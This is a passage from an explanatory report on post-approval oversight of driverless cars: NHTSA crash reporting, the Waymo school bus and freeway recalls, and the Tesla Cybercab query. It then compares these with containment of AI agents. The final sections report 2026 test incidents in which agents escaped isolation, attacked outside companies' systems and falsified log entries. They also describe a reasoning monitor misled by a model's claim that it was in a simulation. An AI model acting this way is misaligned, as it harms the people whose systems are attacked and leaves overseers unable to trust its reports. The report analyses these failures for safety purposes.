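The DSSAD rules would not have applied to McGee's car, because they cover automated driving and not driver assistance. In September 2025, the European Transport Safety Council submitted a paper to the UN on recorders for assistance systems. Stronger protection against tampering can also prevent independent experts from reading the data, unless the law guarantees them access. Greentheonly says that Tesla has since tightened its controls so much that he could not extract the data from a similar crash today.

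### Crash reports to NHTSA

A lawsuit may take years to bring out what a car recorded. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) gets a short account much sooner through a standing order that it first issued in 2021. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) requires named makers and operators to report these crashes on public roads:

| Deadline | Driverless cars and other ADS vehicles | Level 2 driver assistance |
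|---|---|---|
| Five days after the company learns of the crash | A death, hospital treatment, a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user hit, an airbag deployed or a vehicle towed away | The same, except towing |
| 15th of the following month | Other crashes with damage likely to exceed $1,000, and some with less | No report |

The order applies if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash. Otherwise, a company could leave out a crash if the software handed control back one second before impact. A car can count as involved without touching anything, for example if its braking contributes to a collision between two others. The company must report a crash even if it learned of it only from a news story or lawsuit and hasn't verified it. Penalties can reach $27,874 per violation per day, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations.

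The 2025 amendment took effect on 16 June. Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* says it significantly eased some reporting duties. Companies previously had to report the most serious crashes within one day, and there was no $1,000 threshold. An operator no longer has to report that another driver bumped its stationary car and caused $500 of damage. A fall in reports after June 2025 is therefore not evidence that the cars crash less.

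The order runs for three years from April 2025. NHTSA had planned to replace it with a permanent rule, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements*. In 2026 the agency asked for comments on extending and modifying the reporting. Consumer Reports argued in *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* that mandatory reports remain essential.

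NHTSA publishes the reports, but companies may ask it to keep three items confidential: the version of the driving system, whether the car was inside its operational design domain (ODD), and the written description of the crash. Critics say outsiders need these items most. Without a description, a researcher may know that a car hit a cyclist at 12 mph but not which of them ran the red light. In 2025 Tesla kept the descriptions of its robotaxi crashes confidential, while Waymo published most of its own.

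Companies have some reason for secrecy, since a description could reveal how their software works. NHTSA tells them to mark only the specific words that need protection, and it can reject a confidentiality claim. It receives the full text, so the redactions limit outside researchers more than they limit the regulator.

A larger gap for the regulator is that the order covers only crashes. A robotaxi that drives past a stopped school bus without hitting anyone doesn't have to appear in these reports.

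## How are faults found and corrected after approval?

NHTSA learned of Waymo's school bus violations partly from television. In September 2025, WXIA-TV in Atlanta broadcast video of a robotaxi driving around a stopped bus, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). The agency opened an investigation on 17 October, and its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) cites media reports as the prompt. Waymo's own monitoring had found a similar event on 22 September, but the company did not have to report it because there was no crash.

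### From report to repair

Correcting a fault in a fleet takes six steps:

1. Somebody reports an occurrence, or the maker finds it in its own data.
2. Engineers find the cause.
3. The maker or a regulator restricts where or when the cars drive, if the fault is too dangerous to leave.
4. Engineers change the software.
5. They test the change and release it, usually in stages.
6. Somebody checks on the road that the fault has gone.

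The maker does most of this work. Authorities differ in which steps they can force:

| Step | NHTSA | California's DMV | Type-approval authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report | Requires crash reports | Requires data on crashes, failures and stranded cars | Requires reports of serious occurrences |
| Cause | Can demand documents and sworn answers | Can demand an explanation before lifting a restriction | Can ask the maker for evidence |
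| Restriction | Usually relies on the maker | Can restrict or suspend a permit | Can withdraw approval |
| Software change | Can order a recall if it finds a defect | Can keep a restriction until the maker corrects the fault | Can make continued approval depend on it |
| Test and release | Does not approve the new software | Can review evidence before service resumes | Must assess changes that affect the approved system |
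| Check on the road | Can open a recall query | Can restrict the fleet again | Can use the maker's later reports |

On 28 April 2026, the California DMV gained the power to limit a company's fleet size, locations, speed or weather conditions without stopping the rest of the service. The rules, announced in the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), also let police send a company a notice when one of its cars breaks a traffic law. Local emergency officials can close an area electronically, and the company then has two minutes to direct its cars to leave.

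NHTSA has more power over information about autonomous vehicles than over their daily operation. A recall puts a defect and its remedy on the public record, and NHTSA can open a recall query to examine whether the remedy worked. The NTSB also investigates, but it can only recommend changes.

### School buses, 2025–2026

Atlanta's school district reported six cases between May and 11 November 2025 in which Waymo's cars passed school buses with their stop arms out, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). Austin's district had documented 19 such cases by early December. In one, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. NHTSA reasoned that a fleet driving two million miles a week had probably passed stopped school buses elsewhere too.

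In October Waymo's engineers traced the behaviour to the changed prediction software in the August release. On 30 October its Field Safety Committee decided not to wait for the next scheduled release to correct the fault. Between 5 and 17 November Waymo updated the software so that the cars no longer prioritised getting out of another vehicle's way over staying stopped for a bus. Its Safety Board decided to issue a recall on 2 December, after considering how often human drivers pass school buses. The recall report that NHTSA received on 10 December covered 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the new software.

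Austin's school district had meanwhile told NHTSA of five more incidents in November. Some of these may have involved cars still waiting for the update, but the district recorded at least one violation after Waymo had finished installing it. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars away from schools at drop-off and pick-up times. Wilkins reports in *Waymo’s Software Patch to Not Run Down Children Getting Off School Buses* that Waymo disagreed with the district's assessment of the risk and declined.

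On 19 December a Waymo slowed but did not fully stop near a bus while an adult and a child crossed in front of the car. By then bus cameras in Austin had recorded at least 22 violations that school year, with children visible in seven, according to The Independent's *Waymo cars breaking law in Austin despite software update, new video shows*. The district reported two more incidents, on 12 and 14 January.

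The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that on 9 November 2026 NHTSA announced a recall query into 2,895 vehicles because most of the known incidents happened after the remedy was supposedly complete. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

### One symptom, several causes

The November update corrected one cause of the violations, but later incidents suggest there were others. On 12 January the car stopped correctly and passed the bus only after a remote worker gave it a wrong answer, so changing the car's priorities could not have prevented the violation. Waymo had also begun collecting data with Austin's district on buses' light patterns in different conditions, which suggests it suspected its cars were misreading the signals. Atlanta's cases began in May 2025, three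 months before the release that Waymo blamed, so at least one of them probably had a different cause.

Waymo reports no citations since March, which is fairly good evidence that the cars have improved. The company linked 12 citations to the original fault between 25 September and 14 November 2025, or about five every three weeks. Schools were open for roughly 20 weeks between the end of March and early November 2026. At the old rate, Waymo would have received about 33 citations in that time, even without allowing for its larger fleet, so chance would not explain a total of zero.

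But a violation leads to a citation only if somebody notices it and acts. The two districts had reported 25 incidents by early December, more than twice the number of citations (12), and Waymo did not claim that its cars had stopped passing buses. NHTSA and Waymo could both be right if most of the later violations happened between November 2025 and March 2026. In that case, the recall remedy was inadequate and subsequent changes worked better. Even so, the public record would have shown a completed repair for four months while cars kept driving past buses.

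### Closed freeway lanes, 2026

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in November 2025. In 2026 its cars entered closed lanes or construction zones at least 24 times, despite repeated corrections:

| Entries | What Waymo did next |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April: six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs | Restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' awareness of closures |
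| 18 May: seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones | Restricted freeways again on 19 May, updated the software from 16 June and began to resume service on 25 June |
| 1 October to 6 November: eight cars entered closed lanes | Tightened operating limits on 6 November |
| 9 November: three cars entered a coned-off construction zone | Added restrictions on 10 and 11 November |

After the May entries, Waymo took its cars off freeways in the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami (SFist, 2026). On 1 June its Safety Board asked for more information, and a week later it decided on a recall. The report to NHTSA covered 3,871 vehicles, all of which had the new software by 29 June. Waymo had improved the cars' recognition of construction zones and given these zones more priority over other freeway hazards. The cars now slowed down when they detected that they might be in one,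 and remote staff could do more to help.

Waymo counts the next group of entries from 1 October, more than three months after service began to resume. In eight cases the cars failed to recognise lanes closed by cones, patrol vehicles or construction vehicles, according to Tiền Phong. The limits of 6 November were meant to keep cars away from such closures, but on 9 November three more cars drove into one.

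California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November and announced the order on 17 November. It called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety", citing three that entered a closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, probably the three from 9 November, and another that tried to pass highway patrol vehicles slowing traffic on Interstate 280. To have the restriction lifted, Waymo must show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations, according to CBS News.

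Waymo then suspended driverless freeway service in other states but continued testing with specialists behind the wheel. By 11 November, every vehicle had received the interim restrictions. On 19 November, Waymo filed a recall of all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, a figure Rivers also gives. The Straits Times reported on 20 November that the company attributed the entries to unusual circumstances and was still developing the permanent remedy.

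### How can engineers tell that a repair worked?

Parts of the June remedy could help only after the car had recognised the danger. The car would slow down for a construction zone only if it detected the zone. The improved response to emergency vehicles had the same condition, so it would not necessarily have helped with patrol cars on an ordinary stretch of freeway.

Engineers also have to test a retrained network on closures the training team has never had, to find out whether it recognises closures in general or only ones like those in its training data. If the network recognises 100 of these without an error, its true failure rate could still be as high as 3%, by the 3/n formula. At that rate, a fleet that meets 200 closures a week could enter six of them.

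To support a claim of less than one entry in four weeks, the engineers would need about 2,400 unseen closures without a failure. These would have to include barrels, arrow boards, patrol cars and half-finished rows of cones, at night and in rain.

Monitoring the fleet after release is slower and can be misleading. Five cars entered on 19 April, seven on 18 May and three on 9 November, so more than half of the year's known entries happened on three days. All the cars run similar software, so a layout that confuses one may confuse every car that reaches it. Several weeks without entries may therefore mean only that no such layout was on a busy route. If there really were no entries between June and October, anyone checking the remedy in September would have concluded that it worked.

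This clustering also suggests that the operator could use a simple safeguard: when one car enters a closed lane, block that stretch of road on the map for the whole fleet. At Burlingame this might have kept out the second and third cars, though not the first, if the first car or a remote worker had detected the mistake in time.

A fix can also break something else, as the change to prediction broke the cars' handling of school buses, so Waymo has to repeat its older tests for every release. A regulator could ask for those results and for the number of closures the cars have encountered since the update, because miles driven on open freeways are weak evidence of how the cars handle closures.

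### No injuries in the closed lanes

The 11 entries of October and November caused no injuries or collisions. Waymo also reported no collisions from the school bus fault. Its overall rate of injury crashes on surface streets was 82% below the human benchmark up to June 2026. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* reports that accidents involving Waymo's cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the fleet grew, but the company's crash rate per million miles is falling.

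Eleven entries are too few to show that driving into closed lanes is safe. If each entry had a one-in-four chance of injuring somebody, a run of 11 without an injury would still happen about 4% of the time, so the record rules out only very high risks. Road workers are the most exposed, since they may be standing where the car drives, and the surface-street record contains no information about them.

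The DMV's freeway ban seems proportionate, because it left the rest of the service running, at over half a million trips a week across Waymo's cities, and the company had already failed to solve the problem with limits of its own. However, if riders switch to human-driven cars for freeway trips, some may face a higher risk than they would in a Waymo. Nobody can tell from the published figures, because Waymo leaves freeways out of its comparison.

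On 23 January 2026 a Waymo in Santa Monica struck a child who ran from behind a double-parked SUV near an elementary school at drop-off time. The child had minor injuries. Waymo told NHTSA the same day and filed the required crash report five days later, and the agency opened an investigation. Investigators can ask whether the car should have been going more slowly with children and a crossing guard nearby, even if they find no malfunction or broken traffic rule.

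### Warning signs before a crash

Leading indicators, such as how closely a car follows others, could reveal a fault before anyone is hurt. After Britain's Law Commissions proposed a regulator for vehicles in use, TRL's *In use monitoring of AVs Outcome reporting* argued that traffic safety statistics alone are not enough and that regulators need both leading and lagging indicators.

A leading indicator is useful only if it is connected with crashes. In October 2026 the European Commission presented a test of several candidate indicators to the UN working group. The test used SHRP2, an American collection of recordings from ordinary drivers' cars, with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Distance headway, the gap to the vehicle ahead, scored 0.883 at distinguishing crashes from normal driving, and time to collision scored 0.832, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

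These scores are areas under a curve (AUC). To draw the curve, researchers try every alarm threshold and plot the share of dangerous events each catches against the share of normal driving it wrongly flags. The area equals the probability that the indicator rates a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen piece of normal driving. A perfect indicator scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5.

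Headway may have done better because time to collision does not detect steady tailgating. A car travelling 10 metres behind another at the same steady 100 km/h has no finite time to collision, yet it would probably hit the other if the car in front braked hard. A short gap is not always dangerous, though, since 3 metres is normal in a traffic jam. Part of headway's success is also unsurprising, because the gap is bound to shrink just before one car runs into another.

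A high AUC can hide a flood of false alarms, because it does not depend on how rare danger is. *Evaluation of automated driving system safety metrics with logged vehicle trajectory data* (2024) warns that an indicator that raises alarms too readily can still score well. Suppose one catches 80% of dangerous moments and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones:

| | Balanced test | Real driving |
|---|---|---|
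| Dangerous moments | 1,000 | 100 |
| Safe moments | 1,000 | 999,900 |
| Correct alarms | 800 | 80 |
| False alarms | 100 | 99,990 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 89% | 0.08% |

The AUC is the same in both columns. The 2024 paper therefore recommends also plotting precision, the share of alarms that are correct, against the share of dangerous moments caught.

The Commission's test also used human drivers. A driverless car may keep perfect gaps but still crash for reasons that seldom affect people, such as failing to recognise an object, so researchers need to repeat the test on driverless fleets. The Commission plans to add other datasets and field data.

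Neither indicator would have detected Waymo's two recurring faults. A car alone in a closed lane has a long gap ahead and is not about to hit anything. California's new reporting rules add hard braking, system failures and stranded cars, but a car can enter a work zone without braking hard or malfunctioning. To detect these faults, the operator would have to count the violations, along with earlier signs such as closures that the software recognised late. It would also need an outside source, such as road agencies' records, to find closures that its cars did not recognise.

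### Tesla's Cybercab

NHTSA can also question whether a car should have been on sale. On 3 September 2026, Tesla began using its Cybercab, a two-seat robotaxi without a steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, in Austin. The agency opened an audit query the same day, covering an estimated 1,000 vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the agency is examining how Tesla certified the car and how far Tesla relied on its own decision that some federal standards do not apply to the car.

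The query became a special order with 21 requests, which Tesla had to answer under oath. One concerns the federal standard that requires a foot control for the brakes, according to Primary Ignition's *Tesla Cybercab NHTSA Probe Escalates to Sworn Affidavit Demand* (2026). NHTSA proposed in June to drop that requirement for cars that no human will drive, but the requirement remains in force. Other requests ask whether Tesla certified the cars with temporary manual controls and then removed them. Unlike Tesla, Zoox obtained an exemption. Since August, the exemption has let Zoox charge for rides in Las Vegas in its own cars without manual controls, according to Los Angeles Times' *Tesla’s Cybercab launch triggers federal safety probe* (2026).

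*Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Tesla has answered the questions but that the public version of its reply contains no information. Outsiders therefore cannot judge its legal argument. The dispute concerns the car's equipment, not how well its software drives, so a finding in Tesla's favour would not show that the Cybercab drives safely.

If NHTSA finds that the Cybercab does not comply, Tesla will probably need new hardware, an exemption or a change in the rules. The timing matters because *U.S. Safety Agency Sets Oct. 30 Deadline for Tesla Cybercab Answers* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Tesla aims to deliver the first Cybercabs to customers by the end of the year. Waymo could restrict its whole fleet within days because it owned every car, but Tesla would have to physically modify each Cybercab to add a brake pedal.

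## How do these methods compare with containment of general AI systems?

A driverless car's software can do little besides steer, brake, accelerate, signal and ask remote staff for help. General AI systems, such as large language models working as agents on computers, can write and run programs, send messages and use other companies' services, so nobody can list all their possible actions. Containment means limiting what such a system can reach or do, whatever it would otherwise choose. Most of the methods used on cars have a counterpart among the proposals for general AI, although researchers developed some of those proposals independently.

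### Boxes, sandboxes and operating limits

The oldest proposal is to keep a powerful AI in a "box" that cuts it off from the world. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, studied the Oracle, an AI that acts on the world only by answering questions, and found that even this narrow design raises considerable challenges. One is that people act on the answers. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) explains that a skilled enough Oracle in a perfect box might still trick or persuade the people in charge into giving it more control. A geofence doesn't have this weakness, because a car can't persuade an engineer to change the boundary.

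Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016), in *The AGI Containment Problem*, asked how to test an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI about as capable as a person across most tasks. Such a test could itself be dangerous, and developers might learn this only by running it. They therefore wanted a container that stays secure even if the AI turns out to be much more capable than expected. Most of their requirements have a rough match in cars:

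| Requirement for the container | Closest match in a driverless car |
|---|---|
| Block unintended inputs and outputs | Geofence, speed cap |
| Keep logs out of the AI's control | Tamper protection on the event recorder |
| Stop the AI if a check fails, and keep it from removing the check | Runtime monitor |
| Give the same result when rerun on the same inputs | Replay of a recorded drive |
| Restore the hardware to a clean state after a test | Reinstalling an approved software version |
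| Keep simultaneous tests from communicating | None, since a fleet's cars may share information |

Babcock and colleagues grade containment as light, medium or heavy, according to how much it hinders development and use. An AI that may only choose between a few fixed answers is under heavy containment, which leaves it few ways to cause harm but makes it much less useful. Automated valet parking involves a similar trade-off, since a car limited to 30 km/h is easier to make safe but can't take anyone across town.

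Developers now run agents in sandboxes, which are closed-off computing environments. OpenAI uses them to control which programs a model can run and whether its actions can affect anything outside the sandbox. When an agent works outside a sandbox, developers can restrict its permissions. For example, they might let it read a company's files but not delete them, or require a person's approval before it spends money.

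A sandbox is more like a geofence than a full operational design domain (ODD). It only limits what the agent can reach, so an agent may behave badly inside it without doing harm.

Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, proposes an operational design domain (ODD) for general AI that would describe the application, the people involved, the points where harm could enter, the groups that might suffer discrimination, and the assets at risk. Developers would then assess each intended use separately. Khlaaf compares this with aviation, where an authority certifies a particular aircraft design rather than flying machines in general. Without such limits, she argues, a general model has so many possible applications that assessing its safety is impractical.

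Suppose a hospital uses a model to summarise notes for doctors. Its operational design domain (ODD) would exclude advising patients, because that would need different safety evidence. A car can measure rain with a simple sensor, but the hospital's software would have to judge from the text whether a summary had turned into advice. Another learned model might do this, but it would make its own mistakes, as a car's fog detector does.

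### Isolation that was missing

Two sets of tests in 2026 went wrong because the isolation developers relied on was incomplete or absent. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes one of them, a cybersecurity test that OpenAI ran in July. About 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a shared internal service. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was not aware of the attack.

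In September Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in its own cybersecurity tests. In seven runs, its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The models had been told they had no internet access, but someone had misconfigured the test environment and left it connected.

Both companies had switched off some safeguards for these tests. OpenAI says it does this to measure a model's true capabilities. The risk is like that of testing a car on a closed track without its collision monitor while the gate to the public road is open.

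An agent in this position resembles a car that has left its ODD without detecting it. EU law requires an automated driving system to recognise the boundary itself, and Anthropic's models had considerable evidence that they had crossed one. They responded in different ways:

- Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation and carried on. When researchers reran parts of the test, it stood down only if they gave it unambiguous evidence that the internet was real.
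- An internal research model tested its surroundings, wrongly concluded that it was on a copy of the internet, then recognised the error and stopped. In most reruns it continued the attack.
- Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company but assumed that the exercise included it.

Opus 4.7 detected the condition but responded wrongly, as Waymo's car did at the flooded road in San Antonio. Mythos 5 is harder to classify because Anthropic found that it interpreted the evidence in ways that favoured continuing its task, a bias that a car's rain sensor doesn't have.

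Isolation would not have covered every case. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that, in a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet after the testers deliberately gave it access. This failure is closer to that of a car driving badly inside its ODD.

An operator can check before each run that the agent's environment actually has no connection, just as an automated driving system must determine that conditions allow it to switch on. Anthropic believes proper isolation would have prevented all four of its incidents, but it also says Claude should behave appropriately when other safeguards fail. Waymo also needed both kinds of protection against floods.

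### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want AI systems to come with quantitative guarantees. Their approach has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks that the AI meets the specification in that world model. Responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS), the set of formal driving rules, already has all three:

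| Part | In RSS | For an agent that handles a company's email |
|---|---|---|
| World model | Limits on how hard other drivers brake and accelerate | How recipients might act on each message |
| Safety specification | Keep the minimum gap or make the proper response | "Do no harm", or a narrower rule such as "never send customer records outside the company" |
| Verifier | A proof, plus a distance check in the car | A proof or a limit on the probability of harm, covering every message the agent might send |

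The narrow email rule is fairly easy to write down, and software could enforce much of it, but "do no harm" requires a model of how people will react to what they read. Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications on a scale from 0 (none) to 7 (everything that humans might want, in all contexts). Hand-written rules for limited properties, such as a following distance, are at level 3.

One of their examples is a driverless car, which would have a ranked set of driving rules and a model of the traffic situations it may meet. Runtime monitors would check whether the model's assumptions still held, and a backup system with fewer rules would take over if they didn't. This is close to the Simplex architecture, in which a simple controller can take over from a complex one.

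A proof about the world model applies to the real world only if the model is right. If the chance that the model is wrong is at most ε at each step, the guarantee over n steps holds with a probability of at least:

(1 − ε)<sup>n</sup>

Suppose ε is one in 10,000. A five-second braking manoeuvre with ten checks a second has 50 steps, so the guarantee holds with a probability of at least 99.5%. For an agent that takes 10,000 steps, this lower bound is only 37%. Long tasks therefore need a far more accurate world model than short ones, even before allowing for the greater variety of things an agent can do.

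The main objection is that the world may be too complex to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. They also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated and dangerous plans reliably would need accurate predictions, so accurate models must be possible. This second argument is weaker than it looks, because an attacker needs only one plan that works, while a verifier has to cover every plan the AI might choose. People can also predict many things without being able to write down how.

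*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) acknowledges that such world models remain challenging to build. To show that some skills are harder than others to turn into verified code, it notes that a physicist can usually program a rocket-steering algorithm but not the image processing they use to recognise their own mother. Similarly, engineers can verify a car's braking rule but cannot prove that its neural network detects pedestrians.

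### From controlling machines to proving software

The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). When it began in 2024, one aim was to show that AI could work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. Another was to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs against such guarantees.

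Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's thesis as updated in May 2026, reports that frontier AI advanced faster than expected, so the programme moved £18 million from training specialised models to building tools for proofs. It also reports that international agreement on a gatekeeper became less likely. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* adds that the agency dropped a planned second round of projects on machines and infrastructure and now funds eight cybersecurity projects, including work on containing AI agents. The programme ends in late 2027.

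ARIA gives urgency as the main reason for its change of direction, so the change doesn't show that guarantees for physical systems are impossible. But software is a more promising place to start because it avoids the problem of perception. A proof that two programs do the same thing doesn't need a camera or a model of pedestrians. There is also evidence that verified software can withstand attack. Ammann cites an American military programme in which formally verified components resisted sustained attempts to break into real systems, including a helicopter with people on board.

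It is probably easier to prove properties of a sandbox than of the AI inside it. The Simplex proof has the same advantage, because it doesn't depend on how the complex controller chooses its commands. But a containment proof has to cover the whole set-up. OpenAI's agents communicated through a service outside their individual sandboxes, and Anthropic's test environment had the wrong network settings. A correct proof about each sandbox alone would not have ruled out either problem.

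### Monitors that accept the AI's account

Developers also use monitors that read an agent's actions, its written reasoning or both, and can block an action or alert a person. Anthropic tested several on its incidents. Its new live monitors, which can block actions, reliably caught the behaviour. Separate monitors that read the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model had written that its surroundings were simulated, which led them to conclude that nobody was being harmed.

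A car's monitor fails in a similar way if it takes its list of objects from the software it is checking. In both cases, the monitor needs independent information, such as raw lidar data for a car or a network record of the outside computers an agent contacted.

### Event recorders and agent logs

An agent's log can cover much the same ground as a car's event record:

| Event a driverless car must record | Possible entry in an agent's log |
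|---|---|
| Activation, with the software version | Start of a task, with the model version and permissions |
| Request to remote staff, and their reply | Request for a person's approval, and the decision |
| Start of an emergency operation | Action blocked by a monitor |
| Failure of the driving system | Failure of the sandbox or a tool |
| Minimal risk manoeuvre | Order to stop, and what was left unfinished |

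The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems, including those used in hiring and credit decisions, to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The companies that supply or use them must keep any logs they control for at least six months. This is longer than a busy robotaxi's event record may last, but the Act is less specific about what to record. The EU lists 17 kinds of event for a fully automated car, while the Act gives a minimum list only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. Makers of other high-risk systems must decide which events are relevant to risk.

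The Act set August 2026 as the starting date for most high-risk uses, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this to as late as December 2027. The logging duty doesn't apply directly to cars, which the Act leaves to type-approval law, but the Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new rules on AI in vehicles. An agent that writes software will often fall outside the high-risk category, so the duty may not cover the kind of system involved in the 2026 incidents either.

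Logs are useful only if somebody can trust and interpret them. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviewed 44 studies of monitoring, audit logs and similar mechanisms for AI in use. Many proposed a design or built a prototype, but fewer tested one in realistic conditions. Car recorders have been in use for longer, although the Tesla case in Florida shows that investigators may still struggle to get the data.

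Agents may also try to falsify the records of their own actions, a problem that cars do not raise. In the OpenAI incident, agents looked for ways to alter these records. METR found false entries in roughly 7% of the transcripts it examined, all on a small scale. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, adds in the summary *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. Most were trying to satisfy an automated scorer. Even so, an investigator can't assume that a log is accurate if the agent can influence what goes into it. Linking entries with codes, as a car recorder might, would reveal later changes but not an entry that was false from the start, so something outside the agent's reach has to make the record.

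Investigators can replay an agent's decision much as engineers replay a drive. Anthropic had at first attributed its models' attacks to a mistaken belief that the targets were simulated. It later restarted the models from points in the recorded runs and changed the evidence they saw. When the researchers made it clearer that Mythos 5 was not in a simulation, its actions didn't change meaningfully, although it was more likely to acknowledge possible harm. Anthropic now says it should not have relied so heavily on what Claude said. An agent's explanation, like the reason code in a car's event log, may not give the real cause of its action.

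The amount of material also makes investigation harder. A crash investigator usually needs to examine only a few seconds of driving, but METR's team had about 1,300 very long transcripts and delegated much of the reading to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable.

### Safety cases for frontier models

Clymer and colleagues, in *Safety Cases* (2024), carried the idea of a structured safety argument over to the most capable AI models, often called frontier models. They describe four kinds of argument:

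| Argument | Central claim | Closest match in a car |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The model could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried | A parking system too slow to do much damage |
| Control | Outside safeguards would prevent a catastrophe | Runtime monitor, geofence |
| Trustworthiness | The model could cause a catastrophe but will behave well | Evidence of careful and competent driving |
| Deference | Credible AI advisers judge the system safe | None |

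In November 2024, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and the Centre for the Governance of AI published a template for an inability argument about cyberattacks. The developer identifies ways a model could help cause serious harm, chooses test tasks that stand in for them, and shows that the model can't do the tasks. A reviewer can then look for defeaters, such as a missing type of attack or a test that didn't bring out the model's full ability.

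This is probably the easiest of the four arguments to check, but it works only while the model is weak. If a model has broken into real systems, its developer can't plausibly claim that it is unable to. The developer has to rely on outside safeguards or on the model's good behaviour, as does the maker of a car that can travel at 100 km/h.

Few frontier safety cases could add up the expected failures as the school bus example did. Khlaaf points out that engineers can quantify the failures of conventional control equipment, but developers can't do the same for the new and unpredictable failures of machine-learned models. This makes it hard to set a tolerable level of risk. Dalrymple and colleagues also want safety cases with quantitative guarantees, but see this difficulty as a reason to develop better methods.

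Both kinds of safety case can omit a hazard. Anthropic's pre-release checks missed one because they had never included a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no intended solution within the exercise's limits. Anthropic has since added such a test. Similarly, when Waymo's cars drive into a new road closure that its tests did not cover, Waymo has to add that closure to the tests.

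### Duties before and after release

The EU requires an authority to approve a driverless car before it is used on public roads, but has no such requirement for a frontier model. Under the AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must notify the European Commission, test the models and protect them from theft, assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents. Developers who sign a voluntary code of practice also agree to send the Commission a safety report before release, but they don't have to wait for anyone to accept it. The Commission can order restrictions after release, so Europe's system for AI models resembles America's system for cars.

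A California law in force since January 2026 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and to report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. One type of critical incident is a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury, so an agent that breaks into a company's computers without hurting anybody may not meet that part of the definition. The federal order on crash reports has a similar gap for dangerous driving that doesn't end in a crash.

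Some of these duties resemble parts of what UN Regulation 185 requires of car makers, but no frontier AI developer has to convince an authority that its system is safe before releasing it.

Even a strict approval requirement at release would have come too late to prevent some of the 2026 incidents. OpenAI says the model behind most of the activity was a research model it did not intend to release. An AI model under test can reach other people's computers if its isolation fails, whereas a car under test on a private track can't reach distant public roads. California's vehicle permits are a better comparison than approval at release, because companies need permission to test cars on public roads as well as to deploy them. An equivalent for AI would have to apply before a company's first risky internal test.

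### Can an agent simply stop?

Stopping is often easier for an agent than for a car, because a paused program has no momentum and doesn't block a fire engine. But stopping an agent may leave a database half changed, or leave equipment without the continuous control it needs. The agent's earlier actions can also keep causing harm after it stops. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, and pausing the model would not have removed the package from those systems.

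An agent also needs a way to stop. In one of Anthropic's incidents, a version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it couldn't abort its task. A car designer would call this a missing fallback. Developers could give every agent a simple way to report that a task is impossible or outside its limits and then end the run, without treating this as a failure. That wouldn't help if the agent failed to recognise the problem, just as a car doesn't begin a minimal risk manoeuvre for a hazard it hasn't detected.

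### Counting failures

Waymo's researchers can compare injury crashes over millions of miles because most people agree on what a crash is and one urban mile is fairly similar to another. The harms an AI agent can cause include stolen data, bad advice and lost money, and many leave no visible damage.

Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found only the four known incidents at that level of severity. Seven runs in 481 million is about one in 69 million, but this rate is a weak measure of the models' safety because most of the transcripts came from tasks that gave the model no opportunity to attack a real system. A better measure would be how often a model attacks when its isolation has failed, just as wrong passes of school buses should be counted per bus, not per mile. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of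 the time, while two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

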